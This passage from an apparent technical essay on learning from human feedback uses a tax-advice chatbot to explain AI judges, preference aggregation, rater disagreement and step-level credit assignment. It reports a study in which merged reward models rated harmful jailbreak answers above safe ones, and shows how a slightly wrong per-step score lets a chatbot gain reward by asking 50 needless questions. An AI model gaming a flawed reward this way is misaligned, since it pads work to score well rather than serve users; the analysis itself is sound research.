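Broader judgements have gone less well. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested GPT-4o on marking other AI models' answers to a Polish legal exam, giving it the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave higher scores than the official committee and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses the committee had found. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current models.

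Cheap labels also bring less new information than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten AI judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. Ten such judges are worth

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

independent ones. By the same formula, even a thousand would be worth fewer than five. In up to 28% of the comparisons between systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better when the evidence did not support it. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' mistakes on a small set of trusted examples, and for tax advice somebody qualified has to label those.

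Human guidance can also improve AI labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, from July 2025, compared several labelling methods against a set of labels that people had carefully verified.

| Who labelled | Agreement on objective tasks | Agreement on subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with relevant examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

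Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This understates the bias of human raters on questions they can't judge, such as the rent rule. His practical advice, to start with AI feedback and send difficult cases to people, is sounder. The claim that human labels are unnecessary is reasonable for large numbers of routine comparisons, but it is wrong for outcomes, which no judge model can observe.

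### Three ways to spend $10,000

Suppose the developer has two possible answers to each of 100 common tax questions and wants to choose the better one. For 70 questions, both answers lead to the same result but one is clearer, and raters pick the clearer one 84% of the time. For the other 30, the choice affects whether the tax office accepts the user's return. The office accepts 70% of returns that follow the better answer and 40% of those that follow the worse one. The better answer might tell users to keep a diary of their working hours, while the worse one says a short note is enough. Raters prefer the worse answer 60% of the time because it means less paperwork.

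A usable comparison costs $3.20 and an outcome report $10. The reports are honest and come from a representative group of users.

- **Comparisons only.** The developer can afford 31 per question. The majority is right on practically all of the 70 questions but on only 13% of the 30, so he can expect 74 good choices.
- **Reports only.** He can afford ten per question, five for each answer. They identify the better answer for 83% of the 30 questions. They say nothing about clarity, so he guesses on the other 70 and ends up with 60 good choices.
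- **A mix.** For $1,200, an adviser sorts the questions into the two groups, although she cannot predict what the office will do. The developer buys 11 comparisons for each of the 70 questions and 20 reports for each of the 30. He spends just under $9,700 and can expect 97 good choices.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Comparisons only | Reports only | Mix |
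|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 74 | 60 | 97 |
| A usable comparison costs $1.40 | 71 | 60 | 98 |
| A report costs $4.50 | 74 | 63 | 99 |
| A report costs $20 | 74 | 57 | 95 |
| The office accepts 60% of returns that follow the worse answer | 74 | 54 | 90 |
| Raters pick the better answer 60% of the time on the 30 questions | 96 | 60 | 97 |

How often the raters recognise the better answer on those 30 questions matters most, and prices matter much less. If the raters are right 60% of the time instead of 40%, comparisons alone do almost as well as the mix, and the developer saves three months. At 40%, cheaper comparisons make the comparisons-only plan slightly worse, because the developer can buy more ratings per question, and adding raters who are usually wrong makes a wrong majority more likely.

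AI labels change the mix of feedback very little. If they identify the clearer answer as well as raters do, using them saves nearly $2,500, which pays for eight more reports on each of the 30 questions and raises the expected number of good choices from 97 to 98. If the AI judge consistently picks the less clear answer on five of the 70 questions, the expected number falls to 93.

The developer can test the raters for about $1,500 before committing the whole budget. He would buy 20 reports and 31 comparisons on each of five questions from the group of 30, then check whether the majority of raters chose the answers that worked. He doesn't need this test for the rent question, because the law settles it. Three advisers would charge $36 to compare answers A and B and could reply this week, while 20 reports would cost $200.

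## Combining feedback from people who disagree

The rent question has a correct answer that the three advisers know how to find, so if one disagrees with the other two, somebody has made a mistake. Other questions about the chatbot have no correct answer. A nervous first-time filer may want a worked example in every reply, while an accountant may want none. A reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons still gives each reply a single score, so the fitting method determines how much each person's preferences count.

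Some developers avoid disagreement among raters by hiring people who agree with them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how InstructGPT's developers screened raters partly by how often they agreed with the developers' own labels, with 75% as a soft cut-off. Raters chosen this way apply the developers' judgement to more answers than the developers could read, and any disagreement counts as error. This approach is coherent but reveals little about what a varied public wants.

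*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that some labels express no genuine preference, so a split vote does not always mean that raters want different things. Before treating a split vote as a conflict of values, a developer can have the same raters compare the pair again a week later and ask them what they took "better" to mean.

### Fitting scores as an election

Suppose raters compare every pair of answers to a question equally often, and let P_ij be the share who prefer answer i to answer j. If each answer has its own score r, fitting the Bradley-Terry formula means lowering

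$$L=-\sum_{i\neq j}P_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative with respect to r_i to zero gives

$$\sum_{j\neq i}P_{ij}=\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The left side adds up how often answer i wins against each of the others. This sum is its *Borda count*, the score used in the Borda voting rule. Adding σ(0) = ½ to both sides extends the sum on the right to every answer, including i itself, so the right side becomes f(r_i), where f(t) = Σ_j σ(t − r_j). Since f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, the answer with the higher Borda count of any two must also have the higher score.

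*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this for reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can go against a majority. Two people rank three colours red, green, blue, and three people rank them blue, red, green.

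| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | – | 3 | 6 |
| Green | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |

Red wins seven comparisons and blue wins six, although three of the five people like blue best. Red's fitted score is 0.31 points higher than blue's, which implies that red wins 58% of their direct comparisons, but it actually wins 40%. If reinforcement learning starts from a policy that names each colour equally often, with a penalty of β = 0.1, the trained policy names red 95% of the time. None of the five people ranks the colours in the pooled order of red, blue, green.

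Red wins only because the comparisons include green, even though hardly anyone wants green. If raters compared only red and blue, blue would win 3 to 2. Red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the answers that the software draws for comparison, assuming red and blue split the rest equally. So the winner depends on which answers the policy generated as well as on what people think.

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, checked how often this matters on 1,519 survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They estimated how much each political group favoured each option, then calculated Borda rankings while varying how often each option came up for comparison. The ranking could change on 306 questions, and the top choice on 136. The calculations used survey answers rather than comparisons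 of chatbot replies, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to invented examples.

Some developers unintentionally change the voting rule by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores, a step Halpern and colleagues say many have taken. The answer that wins the most head-to-head contests then ranks first, which is blue in the colour example. This preprocessing also discards the margin, so a vote of 51 to 49 counts as much as one of 99 to 1.

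### Standards the reward model never sees

Siththaranjan and colleagues use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. Examples include the rater's identity, her mood and the instructions she received. If half the raters judge a tax answer by how quickly they can act on it and half by how safe it is, the reward model receives a single set of labels that doesn't show that the raters used two standards.

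Siththaranjan and colleagues studied such a mixture in a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in about half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the rest. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

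| Comparisons used for fitting | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy in judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both together | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Each instruction was clear by itself, but merging the two led to accepting a quarter of harmful answers, which no rater had been told to do. The developer could have kept the two sets of labels separate because he knew which instruction applied to each label. When raters interpret the same instruction differently, nobody has a record of which interpretation each label reflects.

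Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that merged scores rank answers by their average benefit if the differences that hidden context creates between raters follow the same well-behaved random distribution for every answer, independently from one answer to the next. The ranking can be wrong when an answer is much better or worse for some people than for others.

### How much average benefit can be lost

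Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how bad this can get. In their model, each user gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each answer, and U(x) is the average benefit of answer x over all users. A user compares two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in benefit multiplied by η, which measures how decisive she is. The *distortion* of a training method is

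$$\text{distortion}=\max_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{best achievable average benefit}}{\text{average benefit of the chosen policy}}$$

A distortion of 3 means that, for the least favourable population, users get a third of the benefit they could have had. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta)=\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

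when there are many possible answers. For Bradley-Terry scores, with no penalty for moving the policy, they proved that distortion is at most D(η)².

| η | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible guarantee, D | Upper limit for Bradley-Terry scores, D² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters become more decisive, because their win rates reveal less about how much they care. Hesitant raters choose more consistently when they have more to gain, while decisive raters pick their favourite nearly every time, whether they gain a little or a lot.

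Suppose 20% of users gain 1 from answer X and nothing from Y, while the other 80% gain 0.1 from Y and nothing from X. With η = 5, the small group chooses X 99% of the time and the large group chooses it 38% of the time. Overall, X and Y each win 50% of comparisons, even though X provides an average benefit of 0.20 and Y only 0.08. Collecting one comparison from each of a million more users would not break the tie.

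The penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting version can greatly increase the distortion of standard RLHF. Gölz and colleagues built cases in which the distortion grows exponentially with η. In these cases, most comparisons involve an answer that the starting policy almost never writes. The scores fit that answer well, but they fit the two answers the policy is choosing between less well. It is not known whether this can happen when the compared answers come from the starting policy itself, which gives developers another reason to collect comparisons on their own policy's outputs.

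All these bounds describe the worst possible population, and a typical one may lose far less. But a good average across a population can hide one group's losses. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies whether a method can give the best possible guarantee to many overlapping groups at once, with only a modest increase in data and computation.

### One severe loss among a hundred users

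A single sentence could cause this problem for the tax chatbot. Suppose one user in 100 receives housing benefit and has to repay €3,000 if she deducts rent without telling the benefits office. Answer S explains the rent rule briefly. Answer W adds a warning about housing benefit, which takes each of the other users 50 cents' worth of time to read. For every 100 users, leaving the warning out saves 99 of them €49.50 worth of time in total and costs the remaining one €3,000.

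Raters then compare S and W. Among the 99% without housing benefit, 60% prefer S, the shorter answer. Even if everyone with housing benefit recognises the danger and chooses W, S wins 0.99 × 60% = 59.4% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher. The win rate would be the same if the repayment were €300,000, because each comparison counts once regardless of the stakes.

The comparisons would favour W only if more than one user in six received housing benefit. Based on the costs, the warning is worthwhile if more than about one in 6,000 receives it. A team of 50 hired raters has a 61% chance of including nobody affected.

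Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case, a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its customers come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly improves its answers for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

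Outcome reports can alert the developer to problems that don't show up in the comparisons. If 2,000 people follow S, 20 of them have to repay the benefit. If each of those 20 has a 5% chance of reporting it, the developer can expect one report on average, and has a 64% chance of receiving at least one. A single report is enough for him to ask an adviser whether the rule exists.

He could still lose that information if the form's only question is whether the return was accepted. The tax office did accept it, and the loss came from a different office, so the form would record this case as a success. The form also needs an open question, such as "Did anything else happen because of what you filed?"

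### Weighing reports by rate and severity

Counting reports can mislead just as badly in the other direction. Suppose the developer switches the next 2,000 users to W, and members of an online forum who dislike the warning send him 30 reports, each saying that the warning scared the writer out of claiming a €200 deduction. He now has one complaint about S and 30 about W.

To compare them, he can estimate the average loss per use:

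$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\frac{s_i\,v_i}{q_i}$$

N is the number of uses. For each report i, s_i is the size of the loss, v_i is the probability that the report is true and that the answer caused the loss, and q_i is the probability that a person with such a loss would report it. Dividing by q_i adjusts for similar losses that nobody reported.

He has one confirmed loss of €3,000 for S and a reporting rate of 5%, so he estimates the loss at 3,000/(0.05 × 2,000) = €30 per use. For W, he finds that only six of the 30 reports match a real conversation with someone entitled to the deduction. If the campaign reached everyone in that position, q is 1 and the loss is 6 × 200/2,000 = €0.60 per use. Even if the six had reported at the usual rate of 5%, the loss would be only €12 per use, so W is the better answer despite receiving 30 times as many complaints.

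The estimate for S is very uncertain because it rests on one report. If harmful cases occur at random, a 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about €0.76 to €167 per use. The developer should therefore investigate the report rather than use it alone as a training label to change the policy. Once an adviser has confirmed the rule, the developer can replace the estimate with better evidence, such as official figures on how many self-employed tenants receive housing benefit.

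Severity weights need their own safeguards because anyone can exaggerate a disappointment, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. As with the labelling rules, the developer should set these values in advance, and base large ones on evidence such as a repayment letter. Financial losses are easy to value, but someone also has to decide how many euros a month of anxiety is worth. Users could help decide this, as members of the public have helped to draft written rules for chatbots.

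### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to record which labels came from the same person. Most pooled datasets leave this out, and Shirali and colleagues proved that no method can reliably rank answers by average benefit without information about raters. With as few as two comparisons from each rater, a developer can estimate how much people differ over a pair of answers and correct DPO for it. In Shirali and colleagues' simulation with three types of user, ordinary DPO favoured answers in the middle that suited neither extreme, while the corrected version moved towards the answers with the highest average benefit.

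Two labels from the same person can be hard to get. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) notes that even a platform with a huge number of comparisons may have few repeated ones from any single user. Repeated labels are easy to get from hired raters, and the only extra work is storing a pseudonym with each label. Changing the question may also help. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for using three-way preferences instead of two-way ones.

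**Modelling the spread of scores.** Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy gives each answer a range of scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer. When raters choose answer a over answer b, fitting lowers

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The spread represents disagreement and not a shortage of data, so it stays wide however many labels the developer collects. He can read the answers with the widest spread to find out what people disagree about. He can also train cautiously, on a low percentile of the range. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a first percentile of about −5. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a first percentile of about −0.2, so the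 cautious policy prefers it.

On the mixed dataset, the harmful answer scored higher in 25.1% of jailbreaks with an ordinary reward model and in 13.4% with a version of this method. The cautious scoring produced this gain, since using the same model's average scores raised the figure to 32.1%. However, accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%, and cautious scoring penalises every answer that divides people, including good ones.

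**Separate models for groups or persons.** A developer who knows which type of user each rater belongs to can fit one reward model per type, average their scores, and use the averages to relabel the data. Shirali and colleagues consider this the practical way to serve everyone with a single policy. Fitting separate models requires more training and storage, and leaves fewer labels for each model. With four equal groups, each model learns from a quarter of the data, which doubles the error bound in Chowdhury and colleagues' formula.

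Using DPO directly is harder. Shirali and colleagues found a version of DPO that would learn the right policy from unlimited data, but it uses only the pairs on which every type of user agrees. They also proved that, with more than three types, any loss with that guarantee has to discard the pairs on which users disagree. If ten types chose independently and at random, all ten would agree on 0.2% of pairs.

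Models can also adapt to individuals. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a hidden description of each user and give it to the reward model as an extra input. That would let the tax chatbot write worked examples for the first-time filer and leave them out for the accountant. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow what people read and reinforce what they already think. The chatbot should still state the same law to every user, including one who likes hearing that her whole rent is deductible.

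**Reweighted losses.** The developer can keep a single reward model but change how much each comparison counts, for example to cancel the effect of near-duplicate answers. In the colour example, if the policy words the blue answer four ways and the red and green answers one way each, blue overtakes red even though nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that weights each answer by the size of the region of possible answers closest to it, so four wordings of blue together get roughly the weight of one. The developer then has to define "close", and software may treat two tax answers as near-duplicates when they differ only by the word "not".

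Reweighting can also help when a reward model contradicts a unanimous preference. Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because the same weights produce all the scores. Halpern and colleagues prove that a simple reward model of this kind can score answer y above answer x even when every rater prefers x. Training favours the comparisons that reduce the total loss most, and these may not include the unanimous pair. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) compares a limit on the size of the weights to a budget that goes mostly to comparisons that are common or involve large differences.

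*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) credits Hollender and Kraiczy with a reweighted loss that respects unanimous choices. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes such requirements as constraints on the scores. *Differential Voting* (2026) designs losses that imitate voting rules other than Borda's. These methods let developers choose a rule, but they still have to justify their choice.

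**Lotteries over answers.** Sometimes no single ranking matches what most people prefer. Suppose Ana ranks the colours red, blue, green, Bob ranks them green, red, blue, and Carla ranks them blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. To match those votes, a reward model would have to score red 0.69 above blue, blue 0.69 above green, and green 0.69 above red, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues show that a more detailed reward model can make this worse, because it distinguishes more answers and so exposes more of these cycles.

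A *maximal lottery* solves this by choosing answers at random, with probabilities set so that no other lottery would beat it in a vote on average. In the cycle, each colour gets a third. In the five-person example, blue gets all the probability because it beats both of the others head to head. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy towards such a lottery by making it compete against versions of itself. Gölz and colleagues proved that the method's distortion equals the lowest possible guarantee, D(η), even with a penalty for moving the policy.

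Nash learning needs a model that compares pairs of answers and a more complicated training procedure than raising a score. Its policy may also give two people different answers to the same question, which is fine for a birthday poem but unacceptable for the rent rule. A lottery based on votes doesn't account for how much people care. S beats W with 59.4% of the vote, so the maximal lottery between them always picks S, just as a majority vote would, and the housing-benefit warning is left out.

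### Raters who try to steer the result

Everything so far assumes that people report what they think, but the two people who like red best may not have. Suppose they really rank the colours red, blue, green. With honest rankings, blue wins by 8 to 7. By putting blue last, they take two points from it and red wins by 7 to 6. If two of the other three people respond by putting red last, blue wins again, by 6 to 5.

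Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied how much damage dishonest feedback can do. They call a method strategyproof if no rater can get a policy she likes better by misreporting her preferences. Two existing methods for combining feedback from diverse raters failed this test, and with one of them a single dishonest rater could make the policy almost arbitrarily bad. By claiming to care intensely about a property that matters to nobody, including her, she can move the policy closer to what she actually wants.

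Complete protection can also make the resulting policy much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, any strategyproof method will in the worst case produce a policy with at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof draws on a classic theorem about voting. A strategyproof method must either follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed answers, and both can be terrible for everyone else.

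One compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each rater and take the median of each learned weight, with some allowance for uncertainty. Suppose five raters value a warning at 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3 points. The mean is 1.8 and the median is 2. If the last rater claims 100 instead, the mean rises to 21.2 but the median stays at 2. Under certain assumptions, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks as she labels more pairs, and the policy approaches the best one as the number of raters and labels grows. For these results to hold, each rater has to label a broad range of answers, and the developer must be able to adjust every property of the policy independently.

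The median also wouldn't change if the fifth rater were telling the truth. She might receive housing benefit and stand to lose €3,000. From preferences alone, the developer can't distinguish her from someone who exaggerates, so any rule that ignores exaggeration will also ignore rare, severe losses. The developer can distinguish them with a repayment letter, which is a good reason to handle such losses through checked reports rather than the vote.

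Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, argue that strategic behaviour is a less pressing concern in RLHF than in elections, because there are far more possible answers and the result is a scoring rule instead of a single winner. That seems right for hired raters who see random pairs on random topics, since they would struggle to work out which lie would help them. It is less convincing for users of a live product, who choose what they ask about and can agree in a forum to rate answers the same way. The usual precautions of capping each group's contribution and drawing users at random help here too.

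### When a compromise is the right result

Red's victory is defensible because all five people rank red first or second, while two rank blue last. If the five share an office and have to paint it one colour, red is a sensible choice. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's rule as favouring broadly acceptable answers over answers that a narrow majority loves and others strongly oppose. They also report the standard criticism that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones.

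Maximising average benefit isn't the only reasonable goal. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but many people would choose the first because it leaves nobody badly off. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats maximising average benefit, resisting manipulation and limiting harm as different goals pursued over the same set of possible results. The developer has to choose between those goals, because collecting more data can't determine which one to pursue.

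He can reasonably accept the compromise that pooled comparisons produce for the chatbot's default tone and length, since every user gets the same default and can ask for something else. He should take the rent rule from the law, and keep the housing-benefit warning even though 59.4% of raters would rather not read it.

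## Tracing a late result back to its cause

After deciding which results to pursue, a developer still has to work out what produced them. Suppose the chatbot prepares a tax return in 20 steps, such as asking about a room, looking up a rule and filling in a box. Each step independently succeeds 95% of the time, and any fault ruins the return, so about 36% of attempts succeed (0.95²⁰). When an attempt fails, the chance that a given step was faulty rises only from 5% to about 7.8% (0.05/0.64). A success is more informative because it shows that all 20 steps were correct.

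*Credit assignment* means working out which earlier actions deserve praise or blame for a later result. It gets harder as the *horizon*, the number of steps or the time between an action and the result, grows. If each of 100 steps has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, and any wrong step causes failure, fewer than 1% of attempts succeed. A failure then raises the chance that any particular step was wrong only from 5% to 5.03%. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on AI systems that carry out long tasks and found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer, in both training and testing.

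In the 20-step task, the result carries 0.94 bits of information. Checking the steps in order and stopping at the first fault yields 3.7 bits on average, but it takes about 13 judgements, so each provides only 0.29 bits. The result gives more information per judgement, but that information is spread over all 20 steps. Suppose the developer wants to compare two ways of doing step seven, one faulty 2% of the time and the other 8%. The better way raises the success rate of the whole task from 34.7% to 37.0%. By the usual formula for outcome tests, the developer needs about 7,000 results for each version to detect that difference. If an adviser checks step seven directly, about 200 checks for each version are enough.

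### Step labels against result labels

The best-known evidence for step labels dates from 2023, when language models were much worse at mathematics. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to difficult problems, one step per line. People marked each step as correct, wrong or ambiguous, and training used the labels only up to the first wrong step. The dataset had 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

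The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. The first scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. They then used each model to choose the best of many solutions to new problems. The step-trained model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems, and its lead over the result-trained model grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On questions from newly published exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the result-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. In calculus, chemistry and physics, taking the most common answer beat the result-trained model.

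The result-trained model had learnt from about ten times as many solutions as the step-trained model, which had learnt from wrong solutions chosen because they looked convincing. To remove these differences, Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions, using their large step-trained model as the labeller. Step labels still worked better at every amount of data. Part of the gap arose because a check of the final answer accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. When the labeller rejected those solutions too, result labels worked noticeably better, though still not as well as step labels.

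The experiment tested only how well the reward models choose among finished solutions, because the researchers did not train a policy with either model. Uesato and colleagues had earlier found similar final performance with both kinds of label on primary-school mathematics.

Step labels also take more work to collect. The dataset has about 11 per solution, whereas the result needs only one, which software could supply by checking the final answer. But the difference in work is smaller than 11 to 1 when a task has no answer key. As Lightman and colleagues point out, someone who has to decide whether a long solution is correct must look for its first mistake anyway. For example, a tax adviser who has read a whole return and found the error needs only a few more seconds to mark it.

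### When results alone are enough

A developer can sometimes work out the value of each step from the final results, without anyone labelling the steps. Suppose the chatbot can check the law, ask about the work room, do both, or do neither. Attempts that do both earn 5 points, attempts that only check earn 3, and attempts that only ask earn 4. If the points for the steps add up, asking is worth 2 points and checking is worth 1. The developer can then predict that attempts that do neither earn 2 points, even without having seen one.

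Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, turned this idea into a theorem. They fit a reward for every step so that the rewards in each recorded attempt add up to its total. If J(π) is the average total that a policy π really earns and Ĵ(π) is the estimate from the fitted rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error is at most proportional to

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

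where H is the number of steps, n the number of attempts, and |𝓡| the number of reward functions under consideration. C measures coverage, here for single steps. For every situation and every action there, it compares how often the new policy would take that action in that situation with how often the recorded attempts did, and C is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose the old policy chose between two options at random in each of 20 steps, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. A new policy that always takes the better option takes it twice as often as the old one did, so C is 2. The old policy produced the new policy's whole sequence of 20 choices about once in 2²⁰ attempts, so the new policy produces it about a million times as often. Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single steps is enough for learning from results, which researchers had thought depended on the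 ratio for whole sequences. They also extended the proof to comparisons between attempts.

They conclude that any advantage of step labels probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms rather than from a lack of information in the results. Step labels could still help considerably in practice. When the number of steps doubles, a developer needs eight times as many attempts to keep the same bound. The theorem rules out exponential growth in the number of attempts, but an eightfold increase is still a lot when each result is a tax return.

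Coverage also fails in ways that matter for the chatbot:

- **An option is rare or missing.** If the old policy asked about the work room in 1% of attempts, a policy that always asks has a C of at least 100 and needs 50 times as many attempts as it would with an even split. If the old policy never asked, no number of results will show what asking is worth.
- **The situation includes the whole conversation.** Long conversations hardly ever repeat word for word, so near the end the ratio for a single step is as large as the ratio for the whole sequence. The developer can describe situations more briefly, but he may drop something important. Advice about a desk is fine until the user mentions a bed in the same room.
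- **One fault ruins everything.** At 95% per step, 36% of attempts reach the end without a fault, which gives a C of 2.8 for a policy that makes none. At 50% per step, one attempt in a million does. An adviser who labels steps can still approve the good early steps of an attempt that later fails.

### What a preference between two long attempts means

The theorem for comparisons assumes that people prefer the attempt with the higher total reward. Most software for learning from preferences makes the same assumption. But a person who watches two long attempts may instead prefer the one with better decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of two short clips of a fast car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped.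 Only the second car has lost any reward by the end of its clip, yet most people would probably prefer its driving.

They measure the quality of decisions by *regret*, which is lower when decisions are better:

$$\text{regret}=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

V*(s_t) is the average total reward from situation s_t onwards if every choice is the best available. Q*(s_t, a_t) is the average total reward if the agent first takes action a_t and then makes the best choices.

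The illustrator's values show that the two standards can lead to opposite choices. Answer A was worth 1 to her on average and answer B was worth 3, but an accepted claim for the whole rent was worth 10. If a rater sees a case in which A led to an accepted claim and judges by summed reward, the rater compares 10 with 3 and chooses A 99.9% of the time under the Bradley-Terry formula. A rater who judges decisions instead chooses A only 12% of the time, because A has a regret of 3 − 1 = 2 whatever the office did, and B has none.

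Knox and colleagues tested whether summed reward or regret better predicted 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short trips by a delivery van on a grid. The participants had learnt what each road, coin and obstacle was worth, so the researchers could calculate both measures. Regret predicted the choices modestly better, with a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means that regret gave a typical recorded choice a probability of about 57%, while summed reward gave it about 54%. Training that assumed regret also needed fewer preferences to produce good policies, though both assumptions led to near-optimal driving with enough data.

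The choice between summed reward and regret as the basis for people's preferences matters most when attempts can end at different times. If people judge equally long clips by summed reward, their preferences stay the same when the developer adds two points to every step. But that change can turn a loss of one point per step into a gain of one, so that a van that used to hurry to its destination never arrives. Regret depends on which decisions are best, so preferences based on it differ between the two cases.

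Developers make a related mistake when they fit a score to people's judgments of decisions and then treat it as an ordinary reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that such a score is an estimate of *advantage*, which is zero for the best action and negative for any other. Adding up exact advantages does no harm, but estimates contain errors. If an error gives a clarifying question +0.1 instead of 0, a chatbot trained to maximise the sum can gain 5 points by asking 50 needless questions. Choosing the highest-scoring action at each step, without adding up the scores, is simpler and safer. An advantage score also already includes a reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, which helps explain why developers can score each chatbot reply separately and ignore later ones.

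Developers can influence which standard people use. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with people rating the van's trips. Showing them each trip's summed reward or regret moved their preferences towards that measure, and so did teaching them to calculate it. When people learnt the rule in one game and then rated another, the effect carried over only for summed reward, perhaps because working out regret had tired them. Rewording the question worked for some measures and settings but not others.

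The adviser can judge the chatbot's work by how it turned out or by how well the chatbot acted on what it knew. These two standards usually give similar results for a single reply, but for a whole tax return, the developer should tell the adviser which one to use. The illustrator's reports always reflect luck, so judging a decision requires averaging many of them.

### Crediting steps in hindsight

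Software can also calculate a score for each step from the final result. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the policy attempt the same task several times and compares each result with the group's average. It then gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so a good question in a failed attempt gets the same penalty as the mistake that followed it.

*Hindsight credit assignment* looks back from the result. If the chatbot asks about the work room in half of all attempts but in three quarters of the successful ones, asking probably helped. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, found an easy way to calculate this. Write q(a) for the probability of action a in some situation, h(a) for its probability among attempts that went on to succeed, and Φ for the chance of success. By Bayes' rule,

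$$\frac{h(a)}{q(a)}=\frac{\Phi(\text{situation after }a)}{\Phi(\text{situation before }a)}$$

so the software needs only the chance of success before and after each step. It works as follows:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at one task. Suppose the chatbot asks about the room in four and answers at once in the other four. Three of the attempts that ask succeed, and one of the others does.
2. The software merges identical situations from different attempts into one graph and counts how often each action led from one situation to the next.
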